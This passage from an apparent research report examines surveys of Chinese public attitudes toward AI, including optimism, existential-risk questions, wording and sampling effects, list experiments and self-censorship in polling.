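This evidence suggests that people in China are more positive about AI than people in most countries, but only moderately enthusiastic. Pew found no country where more than three in ten adults were mainly excited, so China would probably be at or near the top of its list. China would not stand out on worry, since only 16 percent of adults in South Korea were mainly concerned. The comparison is loose, because "hopeful" differs from "excited" and the two surveys were a year apart. It is still a useful check on the commercial polls, since the Chinese survey covered a much broader section of the population.

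### Less optimism in Chinese cities, 2019 to 2023

Surveys by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences suggest that familiarity with AI made people in China warier of it. The academy surveyed 4,000 people in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. Yang and Zhang explain that the target population was the roughly 560 million adult internet users in 287 larger cities. The academy picked 20 cities and filled quotas within each, so the results exclude the countryside.

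Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to average scores out of 100, not percentages of people. Agreement with "I am optimistic about AI" fell between the two surveys, while agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points. Interest in AI as a topic dropped from 67.5 to 59.8. People also became more anxious about keeping up with technology, especially those over 35 and those without a degree. Worry about losing one's job to AI scored about 45 in 2023, below the middle of the scale.

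Yang and Zhang call this a move from "blind optimism" to a more rational attitude. The scores cannot show that attitudes became more rational, because people can also become more pessimistic for bad reasons. News about crime may have contributed. In 2023, 49.4 percent of respondents had followed reports of AI being used for telephone and online fraud, more than had followed any other recent AI story.

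Agreement that Chinese AI is among the best in the world also fell, from about 70 to 60. Yang and Zhang attribute this to the release of American tools such as ChatGPT and the video generator Sora, but OpenAI did not unveil Sora until February 2024, seven months after the second survey.

The fall in optimism does not necessarily contradict Ipsos, which found that the share of Chinese respondents who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose from 78 to 83 percent between late 2021 and 2024. Most of the fall may have happened before late 2021, and a person can become less optimistic while still believing that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

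These surveys are now out of date, as the products they covered show. In 2023 more than 80 percent of respondents had encountered facial recognition and 65 percent smart home devices, but only 12.5 percent had come across "robot writing". For most people in these samples, "AI" meant devices such as facial recognition cameras and smart speakers.

### A small comparison with Germany

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an older academic study, covers specific hopes and fears rather than AI as a whole. Sixty people from China and 52 from Germany each rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do or become within a decade. The team recruited participants through personal networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and family. Most participants were young and well educated.

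The scores below run from −100 to 100.

| Average rating | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 11.9 | 22.2 |
| Personal risk | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| Benefit | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| Overall value | 19.7 | −11.9 |

The Chinese participants saw less risk and more benefit in the developments than the Germans did, and rated them positively overall, while the Germans rated them negatively. These three differences are statistically significant, but the difference in likelihood could easily be due to chance.

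Chinese participants still took risk into account. Brauner and colleagues estimated how strongly perceived risk and benefit predicted the overall rating. Risk and benefit had almost equal weight in the Chinese sample (−0.46 for risk and 0.48 for benefit), whereas benefit counted about twice as much as risk in the German sample (0.72 against −0.34). The two groups differed when they judged concrete developments, but they did not differ significantly on a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI.

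A few of the statements concerned more advanced AI. Chinese participants gave AI surpassing human intelligence a risk score of 40, among the highest in their sample and as high as the score for AI supervising their private lives. But each of the 60 participants rated 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 13 people would have rated any one of them.

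## How much do wording and sampling change the answers?

In three surveys, the share of respondents in China who saw a serious threat from advanced AI ranged from 17 to 68 percent. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Differences in wording and in who answered could each explain much of it, but no two of the surveys put the same question to similar people, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

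### Three questions about existential risk

| | Zeng and Sun, 2021 | Corvino and Li, 2024 | CISS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does strong AI pose existential risks to humans? | How worried are you that machines with AI could eventually threaten the human race? | How threatening to China is uncontrolled general and super AI becoming a reality? |
| Object | AGI and superintelligence together | Machines with AI, at any level | AGI and superintelligence outside human control |
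| Time frame | None | "Eventually" | None |
| Answers | Apparently yes or no | Agree to disagree, with neutral or uncertain | 1 to 5, or "not sure" |
| Sample | 1,032 volunteers, 29% of them working in AI | 1,028 students at two elite universities | About 2,000 adults online, with quotas |
| Result | 68% yes | 17% agree | 29% high or very high |

Corvino and Li asked students about "machines with AI", a phrase that covers robot vacuum cleaners as well as strong AI, which by definition matches or exceeds humans. Only half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than humans, so many of the others were judging machines they expected to remain less capable.

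CISS described the most alarming object of the three, but its figure is less than half of Zeng and Sun's. Other features of the question may have lowered the figure. Respondents rated the threat to China rather than to humanity, on a list that included Taiwan and rivalry with the United States. They could also consider how likely the threat was.

The 2021 question also required less for a yes, since someone could agree that AI might threaten the human race without being worried about it. Corvino and Li print their question as "How worried are you" but report the answers as agreement and disagreement, so it is unclear which labels the students saw.

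The time frame probably doesn't explain the students' low figure. "Eventually" sets no limit, so the figure should include everyone who expects a catastrophe at any date. Dates may also affect answers less than one would expect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment with 2,440 American adults in which shorter timelines for AI made them only slightly more anxious about losing their jobs.

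The surveys differ in what they asked about, who might be harmed, the time frame, the answer options, the sample and the year. Three percentages are too few to separate the effects of these six differences. Because the question changed each time, the results of 68, 17 and 29 percent, in order of date, also don't show that concern fell sharply and then partly recovered.

A pollster could isolate the effect of wording with a split ballot, in which a random half of the sample answers a question about "strong AI" and the other half one about "machines with AI". With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of more than about four percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

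Some evidence suggests that the question mattered more than the sample. In the 2021 survey, honored experts answered the existential risk question almost the same way as participants as a whole, although the experts were far more senior. If that difference in background mattered so little, attending an elite university probably doesn't explain most of the 51-point gap. This evidence is weak because everyone in that survey had chosen to answer questions about strong AI.

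### Different questions for the same people

Comparing answers within one sample avoids differences in who answered. The students ranked misaligned AI last among likely causes of human extinction, but when they ranked AI risks by how concerning they were, existential risk received the second-most first choices.

The 17 percent who saw AI as a threat to the human race could have put existential risk in second place on their own. The list of AI risks seems to have had seven options, and surveillance led with 26.64 percent of first choices, so existential risk, in second place, must have had between about 12 and 27 percent.

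An item's place in a ranking depends on what else is on the list. If Corvino and Li had listed camera surveillance and online tracking as separate risks, the votes for surveillance might have split, leaving existential risk in first place. A ranking also doesn't measure how large people think each risk is. Two people can rank the causes of extinction in the same order even if one thinks extinction is almost impossible and the other expects it within decades.

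The same problem affects comparisons over time. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan asked roughly 12 people in China's AI policy community to rank seven AI risks in early 2024 and again in early 2026. Job losses rose from sixth place to second, almost level with misinformation, and both were far ahead of the other options, including catastrophic risk. Participants may not have become less worried about catastrophe, because a risk can fall behind in a ranking when people become more worried about another one. Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific", and with so few participants, two or three people could change the order.

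The contrast is sharper in CLAI's 2023 survey on the pause letter, where only a third of the 566 respondents favored a pause but 91 percent wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for large models. At least 288 of the 340 people who opposed a pause or doubted it would work must have wanted the rules. The same people can seem opposed to restraint or almost unanimously in favor of it, depending on which question a writer quotes.

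Wording explains only part of the difference, since a pause and a set of rules are different policies. But the main pause option specified a length and a threshold, which made its drawbacks easier to imagine, while few people object to "ethics" and "safety" in the abstract.

### Cut-offs and middle options

Respondents decide for themselves how much risk is enough to answer yes to a yes-or-no question, but when they answer on a scale, the pollster decides afterwards which answers count as concern. The published figures for 2024 and 2025 count only people who clearly expressed concern, and other ways of counting the same answers give very different results. The CISS figures below include the correction for its percentages adding up to more than 100.

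| Method of counting | CISS: uncontrolled AI | Corvino and Li: threat to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Only clear concern | 29% | 17% |
| Middle and unsure answers left out | 44% | 21% |
| Everyone except those who disagreed or rated the threat low | 63% | 36% |

If CISS had made people in the middle choose a side and they had split like everyone else, 44 percent would have expressed concern. If they had all leaned toward concern, the figure would have been 63 percent, close to the 68 percent of 2021. The answer options alone could therefore explain most of the gap between those two surveys. They could not explain most of the gap for the students, because even the highest possible count of concerned students is only 36 percent.

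Middle options also complicate comparisons between CISS's own surveys. In 2025 CISS added middle and "don't know" options to some questions. When it asked whether the world was safe, 49 percent said yes, 33 percent were neutral and 18 percent said no. Excluding the neutral answers raises the share who said no to 27 percent.

CISS says it removed the middle answers and rescaled the rest so that it could compare years. This is reasonable only if neutral respondents would have split in the same proportions as everyone else without a neutral option. Some people may use "neutral" as a mild way of saying things are going badly, in which case the rescaled figures would be too positive.

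### Leading words and translation

The word "uncontrolled" in the CISS item already implies harm. Respondents who weren't worried about AGI in general still had to rate an AGI that humans had failed to control. Even so, 37 percent called it a low or very low threat.

A single word can change survey answers considerably. *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*, a survey experiment unrelated to AI, reports "rather substantial" effects. Definitions that include "killing" and "suicide" appear to help opponents of assisted dying, while portraits of suffering patients appear to help supporters. A proposal may also seem more moderate when the survey includes a more extreme one. Similarly, runaway AI may seem remote when a survey also asks about a dispute over Taiwan.

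American evidence on AI points in the same direction. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found more support for AI among people who read text presenting it as social progress than among those who read text presenting it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures, including some of menacing AIs from movies, made no difference on their own, but they changed the effect of the text.

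Translation can unintentionally change a question. This may have happened when Corvino and Li replaced "transformative AI" with "frontier AI". Neither term appears in the published English version of their nine questions, so the Chinese term may have appeared only in an introduction or explanation, but it could still have influenced what students pictured. In April 2024, most people took the newest AI to mean chatbots, and a student picturing a chatbot had less reason to fear for humanity.

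Corvino and Li say they framed each question so that people would probably give the same answer in either language. They do not mention using back-translation, a common check in which a second translator puts the Chinese version back into English and researchers compare the result with the original. *The Effect of Implicit–Explicit Followership Congruence on Benevolent Leadership*, a study of Chinese family firms, used this method.

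Answer labels can also change in strength when translated. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites research that scored how strong such labels seem to people. In English, "good" scored 74 and "very good" 87, while the equivalent Japanese labels scored 91 and 101. If Chinese labels differ from English ones in this way, the same opinion could produce different percentages in China and the United States.

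### An experiment with news about trade

The best evidence of how easily answers change comes from experiments in which similar groups read different material before answering. CISS included one in its 2025 survey, though it was about US-China trade rather than AI. Three groups read news reports with different tones and a fourth read nothing. All four then rated the United States out of 100.

| Text read before answering | Average rating of the United States |
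|---|---|
| Negative news | 35.27 |
| None | 40.67 |
| Positive news | 48.05 |
| Neutral news | 49.82 |

The ratings differed by almost 15 points depending on the text. CISS does not report the size of each group, but if each had about 500 people and individual ratings typically varied by 25 points around the average, chance could produce differences of about three points. The small gap between positive and neutral news could then be due to chance, but the other gaps would be too large to dismiss as chance.

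Neutral news raised ratings at least as much as positive news, so a positive tone may not have been needed to raise them. People who read nothing may have answered with years of bad news about the United States in mind, while reading a calm report may have briefly drawn others' attention away from it.

Answers to more specific questions changed much less. The share who thought that the trade war hurt both countries was between about 47 and 52 percent in every group. "Complete" support for countermeasures was 56 percent among people who had read nothing and 49 percent among those who had read positive news. Many people in China already had firm opinions about the trade war. Presumably fewer had firm opinions about AGI, so a news story or a questionnaire's introduction might change answers about AGI more, but CISS did not test this.

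Framing does not always change survey answers. In an experiment with 2,959 Chinese respondents, *Framing Foreign Aid* found that framing had no average effect on attitudes to China's foreign aid, for which support was already high.

### Experiments on AI with Chinese respondents

No published experiment seems to have varied the wording of a question about AGI or human extinction for people in China. The closest experiments are about jobs and everyday AI tools.

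*Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with participants recruited through the online platform Credamo. In the second, 266 participants read an invented forecast that AI would replace 58 percent of human jobs by 2033. Some then saw a list of the industries affected, while others saw the same list with a percentage beside each industry, adding up to 58. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, ten statements about AI as a threat, including one that it directly threatens human safety in the long run.

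The average threat score was 4.86 among people who saw the plain list and 4.27 among those who saw the percentages. If scores followed a bell curve, about 74 percent of the first group and 58 percent of the second would have scored above the midpoint. A pollster could report this as a 16-point difference in fear of AI, although everyone had read the same overall forecast.

The percentages still calmed people when they added up to 59 percent and the other group's forecast was still 58. Wu and colleagues explain that people treat a list of industries as accumulating evidence, but average a list of small percentages and conclude that the whole is less likely. When the team measured tolerance of ambiguity, the effect appeared only among people with high tolerance.

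Another possible explanation is that some participants found the forecast confusing and therefore less believable. In the English translation of the materials, one group read that 28 percent of the replaced jobs would come from services and 30 percent from other industries. Taken literally, those figures leave 42 percent unaccounted for.

Texts about the risks of AI had a larger effect in an experiment on attitudes to tools such as DeepSeek and Doubao. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, analyzed answers from 984 Chinese internet users, who rated their attitude to using such tools from 1 to 9. Ratings were 0.7 points lower among people who read a text about ethical problems than among those who read nothing, 1.0 lower after a text about harm to society, and 2.0 lower after one about personal losses such as jobs and private data.

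The text on personal losses gave many alarming figures, including a 35 percent fall in the income of low-skilled workers, so the figures may have affected the answers as much as the topic did. Ma and colleagues also had no group that read a neutral text. In the CISS experiment, neutral news alone moved ratings by nine points out of 100, so a comparison with people who read nothing can be misleading.

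Both teams measured attitudes right after people read the texts, when the effect was probably strongest. In *Public Perceptions of AI's Influence on Employment*, Shen (2025) registered a related experiment with 800 adults in Guangzhou's shopping districts. It would reach some people who never join online panels, but the registry lists no results.

### Habits of answering

Response styles are habits of answering that do not depend on the question. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which researchers call acquiescence. Others prefer the ends or the middle of a scale. If these habits vary between countries, two populations with the same opinions can produce different poll results.

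Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, does not seem to explain Chinese optimism about AI. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with positive statements about AI, as did Corvino and Li, but people who agree with everything would also agree with worrying statements. In Corvino and Li's survey, 64 percent of the students rejected the idea that AI could threaten the human race. In the 2025 Ipsos data that Stanford HAI presents, excitement about AI was very high in China, while fewer than half of respondents there were nervous.

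Evidence from psychology also suggests that Chinese respondents do not have a strong tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of content (acquiescence). *Vicarious experiences of touch (mirror touch) in a Chinese sample* finds that Chinese scores on several questionnaires are not generally higher than Western scores. *Clusters of cultures* reports that acquiescence is more common among older and less educated people. Chinese surveys on AI include few such people.

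Studies conflict on whether Chinese respondents favor the middle of a rating scale. *The Effect of Implicit–Explicit Followership Congruence on Benevolent Leadership* cites research in which Chinese respondents chose the midpoint more often than Americans did, and for that reason used a six-point scale, which has no midpoint. However, Courtright and Pashupati, in *Lost in translation?*, report on a survey of 20,000 people in which China was among the five countries, out of ten, most prone to extreme answers. Respondents in Japan preferred the middle, so generalizing about East Asia is risky.

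In the CISS survey, "medium" was the most common rating for 15 of the 17 threats, and 12 threats received more medium ratings than uncontrolled AI did. If people had chosen "medium" mainly to avoid admitting that they knew nothing about AGI, we would expect uncontrolled AI to have received unusually many medium ratings.

Courtright and Pashupati recommend scales with seven or ten points, which reduced all three habits in their study. Harzing and colleagues tested both rankings and longer scales with 3,679 students in 16 countries, including Taiwan but not mainland China. They found that rankings generally worked better. In a ranking, respondents can't agree with every option or put them all in the middle.

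The students' ranking of causes of extinction is a useful check on the other comparisons with the United States. AI came last among both the Chinese students and American adults, so the two groups look alike on this question, although the Americans could still consider every cause more likely than the students do.

### Margins of error

The margin of error is about two percentage points for a random sample of 2,000 people, and 10 or 11 points for one of about 62 at the levels of agreement the honored experts reported on the main questions in 2021. Both margins are hypothetical because neither the CISS respondents nor the experts were a random sample.

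Even so, they show that nobody can call the experts more worried than everyone else. On existential risk, 72 percent of them said yes, compared with 68 percent of the full sample. The experts belong to the full sample, so the proper comparison is with the roughly 970 other participants, of whom 68.2 percent said yes. The difference is about four points, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28/61 + 0.68 × 0.32/971) ≈ 0.116,

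or nearly 12 points. Even with random samples, these results would be compatible with the experts being eight points less likely than the others to see an existential risk, or 16 points more likely. It would take about 1,100 experts to distinguish a four-point gap from chance.

### Who joins an online panel

If a survey includes too many people from one group, the resulting error is

(group's share of the sample − its share of the population) × (difference in opinion between the group and everyone else).

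About 84 percent of CISS respondents in 2024 had a college degree or a vocational college qualification. If only a fifth of Chinese adults have one, the sample overrepresents this group by 64 percentage points. A 10-point gap between this group and other people in how likely they are to see uncontrolled AI as a high threat would then shift the survey's estimate of national concern by 6.4 points, about three times the margin of error. The survey would understate concern if this group were less likely to see a high threat, and overstate it if they were more likely to.

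It is hard to say which is closer to the truth. Educated people in most countries are more favorable to AI, but they may also have heard more about the dangers of AGI.

Online panels tilt toward young, educated people in cities, who are more likely to have internet access, find out that the panel exists, and be willing to fill in questionnaires on a screen. The average age in Ma and colleagues' sample was 31, and most respondents had been to college. The researchers consider their results a better guide to China's internet users than to the whole population.

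Some respondents also rush. Ma and colleagues kept only people aged 18 to 80 who took between 30 seconds and five minutes to finish. This removed 233 of 1,217 questionnaires, almost a fifth.

Pollsters can correct part of the skew by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. But weighting, like quotas, doesn't correct for differences between the people in a group who respond and those who don't. For example, a 65-year-old farmer who fills in online questionnaires about AI is probably more interested in technology than most farmers of that age.

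## Do Chinese respondents tell pollsters what they think?

Many people in China overstate their support for the national leadership when a pollster asks them directly. The largest estimates put the overstatement at 25 to 30 percentage points, though some researchers find much less. Nobody seems to have made similar estimates for opinions about AI. Indirect evidence suggests that people are fairly frank about the technology but perhaps less frank about the state's role in it.

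The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for expressing a view, in public or to a pollster, that differs from one's private view. Fear of punishment is one motive. In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, Truex (2025) writes that he has never heard of anyone getting into trouble over a survey answer, but respondents can't know who will see what they write. He also quotes the scholar Yasheng Huang's warning that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a survey as an exam and try to guess the standard answer, which they may do even without fear.

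Others don't answer. Truex and his student Xiaoxiao Shen estimate that roughly 10 percent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes toward the regime in surveys. But a low refusal rate doesn't prove that people answer honestly. In *The shadow of social desirability bias*, Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) compared four earlier studies and noticed that better educated and richer people refuse less often but tend to falsify more. Polls about AI mostly reach such people, so the small share of "not sure" answers about uncontrolled AI in the CISS survey is weak evidence that respondents were candid.

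### How a list experiment works

A list experiment (also called the item count technique in EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*) estimates how common a sensitive view is without asking anyone to state it. Researchers randomly split the sample in half. One half sees a short list of harmless statements, and the other half sees the same list plus the sensitive statement. Respondents say how many statements they agree with, but not which ones.

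In an invented example, 1,000 people take part. The short list has three statements: "I enjoy spicy food", "I prefer trains to planes" and "I would like a bigger home". The long list adds "The government should stop companies from building strong AI".

| | People | Average number of statements agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Short list | 500 | 1.40 |
| Long list | 500 | 1.65 |

Because the lists were assigned at random, the three harmless statements should get about the same agreement in both halves. The difference between the averages, 1.65 − 1.40 = 0.25, must come from the added statement, so about 25 percent of people agree with it. If only 10 percent said they agreed when asked directly, about 15 percent were hiding their view.

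An answer of "two" protects the respondent because it could mean any two of the statements. People who agree with all four aren't protected, so researchers choose a set of harmless statements that few people would accept in full.

The method is also imprecise. If individual counts typically differ from the average by one statement, a list experiment with two groups of 500 has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.12, or 12 percentage points. Asking the same 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about three points, and a list experiment would need about 16,000 people to match that.

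### Results on political questions

Truex describes two online studies that found substantial concealment. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) estimated that 24.5 to 26.5 percent of respondents censored themselves. Carter, Carter and Schick ran two surveys in 2020, each with about 2,000 people and census-based quotas. About 95 percent of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, but the estimate from the list experiments was only 65 to 70 percent.

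Hickel replies to the skeptics in *Support for government in China* that list experiments add errors of their own, partly because some respondents answer carelessly. People who pick a number at random will average half a statement more on the long list, because it has one more option, and this pulls the estimate toward 50 percent. But if Xi's true support were 95 percent, more than 60 percent of respondents would have to answer at random to bring the estimate down to 67 percent, so carelessness could explain part of the gap but hardly all of it.

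Li and colleagues used a much larger list experiment in a 2015 national household survey. Interviewers asked people face to face how many of four groups they trusted: doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers. For a random part of the sample, the list also included county or district officials. The answers of 12,156 people imply that 23.4 percent trusted these officials, give or take five points. In a different national survey a year earlier, 37.8 percent of people in the same prefectures gave such officials at least 6 out of 10 for trustworthiness.

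Random answers can't explain this 14-point gap, because they would have pushed the lower figure up toward 50 percent. Using 6 as the cut-off might explain some of it, since a stricter cut-off would have lowered the direct figure.

Concealment can also distort comparisons between groups. In the direct survey, people with pensions or health insurance trusted officials more than others did, but this link disappeared in the list experiment. The same could happen in polls on AI. In Edelman's 2025 poll, for example, rich respondents in China were less likely than poor ones to expect generative AI to leave them behind. If richer people were more inclined to hide their pessimism, the poll would overstate that gap.

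People conceal their views more on some subjects than on others. Dai (2014) ran a list experiment in Beijing for a thesis and found that respondents censored themselves especially on fundamental political questions and were more candid on economic ones. Most questions about AI seem closer to the economic ones.

### Studies that find little fear

Lei and Lu (2017) tested for fear more directly. They told some people that the Communist Party was sponsoring the survey and gave others a standard face-to-face interview. According to an account that Hickel quotes, the first group was not significantly more likely to skip questions and did not report more trust in the political system. This is good evidence that naming the party doesn't frighten people further. But the result would look the same if both groups had been cautious, because respondents who already assumed that the party could see their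 answers had no reason to change them.

Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang (2018), in *Who is afraid of the Chinese state?*, first asked adults in China to rate television advertisements instead of asking about politics. Respondents gave higher ratings after seeing the name of a central party institution. They did not associate the advertisements with the state, so they had no reason to flatter it. Those who rated the advertisements more positively after seeing the name also reported more trust in the government. Stockmann and colleagues therefore doubt that fear explains the high reported trust. Their result suggests that much of the goodwill is real, although someone can like the party in general and still hide a complaint about one leader or policy.

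Li (2025), in *Political Trust in China*, reviews both sides and judges that experiments have not settled the debate. The two sides disagree partly because their methods measure different things. Lei and Lu, and Stockmann and colleagues, looked for fear, while a list experiment detects misstated views whatever the reason, including the habit of giving the standard answer. Both sides could be right if many people exaggerate their support without being afraid.

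The two sides also disagree less about the overall level of support than their dispute suggests. Even Carter, Carter and Schick estimate that a clear majority supports Xi. Truex thinks that reported support is almost certainly inflated but that actual support is still broad.

### Which AI questions are sensitive?

Unlike a question about trust in Xi, a question about whether AI threatens humanity has no obvious official answer. When Corvino and Li surveyed students in April 2024, China was promoting its AI industry but had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risks. A student looking for the official position could have found support for either answer.

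Corvino and Li thought two of their nine questions had political implications: whether the Chinese government should regulate AI, and whether AI would be safe without US-China cooperation. They noted that the majority answer to each matched the government's preferences.

If students exaggerated their agreement with the government on these two questions by 25 points, about as much as in Robinson and Tannenberg's study, support for regulation would fall from 85 to 60 percent, still a majority. The share who doubted that AI would be safe without cooperation would fall from 61 to 36 percent, so the result on regulation is more robust. Both questions are surely less sensitive than one about the national leadership, which makes the adjusted figures closer to a worst case than to an estimate.

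The same reasoning applies to the threat to humanity, where the students were 27 points below the Americans in the YouGov poll. Concealment could explain the whole gap only if students were as guarded about the dangers of AI as people are about Xi, which is hard to believe.

Fewer students gave neutral or uncertain answers to the two political questions than to the questions about a pause or the threat to humanity. If wary students had been using those answers to avoid stating their views, we would expect the reverse. But students who recognized an official answer and gave it would also produce this pattern.

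A list experiment could replace some of this guesswork, but nobody seems to have published one on AI in China. One with 1,028 students would have had a margin of error of about 12 points, small enough to detect concealment on the scale found for Xi but too large to detect a difference of a few points.

### Surveillance as the students' top concern

The students' ranking of AI risks is the best evidence against blanket self-censorship. They put surveillance or loss of privacy first, a politically awkward answer in a country where, as Corvino and Li point out, the state has greatly expanded its camera networks, often with facial recognition.

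However, the option didn't specify who was watching, so students could have chosen it with shopping apps in mind. People in China openly criticize commercial surveillance. The Star's *Chinese people increasingly alarmed over use of facial recognition* (2021) reports a survey by the think tank of state media outlet Beijing News, in which 87 percent of 1,515 respondents opposed facial recognition in commercial areas.

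Some people also voice doubts about state-run systems. Kostka (2023), in *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts*, analyzed online survey answers about facial recognition, contact tracing apps and China's social credit system. She found a small but significant group of doubters across China, Germany, the United States and Britain. The student ranking doesn't show how many of the students worried about surveillance would have criticized the government by name.

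### Paying students through WeChat

Corvino and Li describe the responses as anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid, and the researchers used IP addresses to screen out people from elsewhere. "Confidential" would be more accurate, since students had to trust the researchers not to connect their names with their answers. A WeChat account is normally tied to a phone number, and according to Sixth Tone, China requires SIM card buyers to register their faces.

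An online experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan gives some idea of how much awareness of surveillance might affect survey answers (Karpa 2026, *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*). Reminding people that the government could access information about their online activity reduced the response rate to sensitive political questions by 3.3 percentage points. The drop was 6.1 points among people who regularly followed foreign media, a group that may resemble students at elite universities. Assuring people that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference.

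Asking for a WeChat ID could have worked as a similar reminder, and a promise of anonymity might not have cancelled its effect. But Karpa measured skipped questions, not false answers, and the questions were about subjects such as domestic politics and geopolitics. The effect on a question about whether AI will outsmart humans is probably smaller. Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of repercussions was hard to control for. They could have reduced the problem by collecting the IDs on a separate form not linked to the answers.

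### Sincere views under managed media

A list experiment detects only views that people hide. People who like AI after years of favorable coverage will honestly include a statement praising it in their count, so the estimate will match the answers to a direct question. Polls can therefore be free of preference falsification and still reflect what the government allows people to read and watch.

In experiments in China, described in *How Government-Controlled Media Shifts Policy Attitudes through Framing*, Pan, Shao and Xu showed people state television news on issues where the government had reversed its position. The coverage moved viewers' attitudes toward the new position. If the leadership turned against AGI, the public might become less optimistic about it too.

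In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) showed people short videos about a proposed public security law. Nationalist videos supporting the law reduced the share of people willing to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, while critical videos increased it by 6.6. The relative changes they report imply that this share was about 11 percent among people who saw neither kind of video, about 7 percent after a nationalist video and about 18 percent after a critical one. The critical videos may have persuaded people that the law was bad or shown them that it was safe to say so, and these two effects can be hard to separate in practice.

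People's views also depend on what they know about a technology. *Knowing Is Disturbing* describes a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China about digital surveillance and censorship. Learning more about these controls only slightly strengthened people's negative emotions but greatly reduced their positive ones. Some people may sincerely approve of such technology in a poll only because they know little about how the state uses it.

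### What people can say about AI

Chinese media discuss the threat to jobs openly. The state-run *Workers' Daily* has published a series on protecting labor rights in the "AI wave", according to Energy Connects' *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights*. Geopolitechs describes a vigorous debate among scholars and journalists. It lists an article in the party newspaper *Study Times*, by a researcher at a government think tank, among those that treat severe AI unemployment as a real prospect.

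Ordinary people also speak openly about their fear of losing work to AI. Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing, lost his job along with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked whether AI could soon replace human coders. He told his story under his own name in *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026). Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that an economics graduate asked "Will I be replaced by AI?" on the social media platform Xiaohongshu. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* reports that when state media praised a court ruling against an AI-related dismissal, many users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu doubted it would help workers. Respondents therefore have little reason to hide such fears from a pollster.

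The government seems more concerned about visible layoffs and unrest. It has warned employers not to cut jobs openly, according to The Next Web's *China’s state-run Workers’ Daily calls for a ‘dam’ to protect labour rights*. The Manila Times' *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026) describes companies trying to adopt AI without conspicuous job losses. If they succeed, people may sincerely give pollsters too low an estimate of how many jobs AI has already replaced.

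Censors may treat protest differently from complaint. Sheehan had heard of a strike connected to the public outcry over robotaxis in Wuhan, but he found no trace of it online. He couldn't tell whether censors had removed the evidence or the strike was only a rumor. Removal would fit a 2013 study by King, Pan and Roberts, which found that Chinese censors allowed criticism of the government but silenced posts that could lead to collective action.

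Censors also have broad powers over gloomy posts in general. Fortune (2023) reported that China's internet regulator listed posts promoting "the wrong career values" among the targets of a 2023 campaign against online pessimism. An official could stretch that phrase to cover a post saying that AI has made studying pointless, but there is no evidence that any official has done so.

Nobody seems to have measured how censors treat posts about AI escaping human control or causing human extinction. CLAI and CISS have both asked about these risks and published the results, so the subject is clearly not taboo among researchers. A call to stop China's AI laboratories would be more sensitive, because it would challenge government policy. Polls may therefore measure fear of AI more accurately than opposition to building it.

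## Why do Chinese respondents report more optimism about AI?

Writers have offered five main explanations for Chinese optimism about AI: decades of rising incomes, useful products, confidence in the state, cultural tradition and fear of falling behind. Useful products and the hope of material gain fit the surveys best, but no explanation fits every survey, and most explain attitudes to AI products better than attitudes to AGI. Chinese respondents also report considerable worry about AI. In 2025, internet users in China were about as likely as those in the United States to fear that AI could take their jobs.

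In *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, attributes the optimism to practical benefits in everyday life, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change, and does not mention fear.

### Growth and rising incomes

China's GDP per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, according to Sheehan. A 60-year-old in China today has watched one technology after another arrive while people became richer and moved into better jobs. In Sheehan's view, officials concluded that growth would make up for the lost jobs, and many ordinary people had a similar gut feeling.

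The technology writer Afra Wang illustrates this with her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock. Her grandmother now has a smartphone and shops online regularly, and delivery drones fly above her apartment. *Where are China’s AI doomers?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the New York Times article, quotes Wang as saying that AI looks like "the next turn of a wheel" that has only gone forward.

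Experience with consumer technology may matter more than GDP. *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, contrasts the past 20 years in China and the United States. In China, mobile payments, online shopping and delivery services gave people access to more goods and new kinds of work, even in remote areas. Americans spent much of that time arguing about teenagers on social media, false information, privacy and the power of technology companies.

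People in India, Nigeria and several other emerging economies report attitudes similar to those in China, although few countries have ever grown as fast as China. This suggests that past growth is not the main cause of Chinese optimism. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, suggest that people in emerging economies have more to gain from AI. If so, hope for future growth would matter more than memories of past growth.

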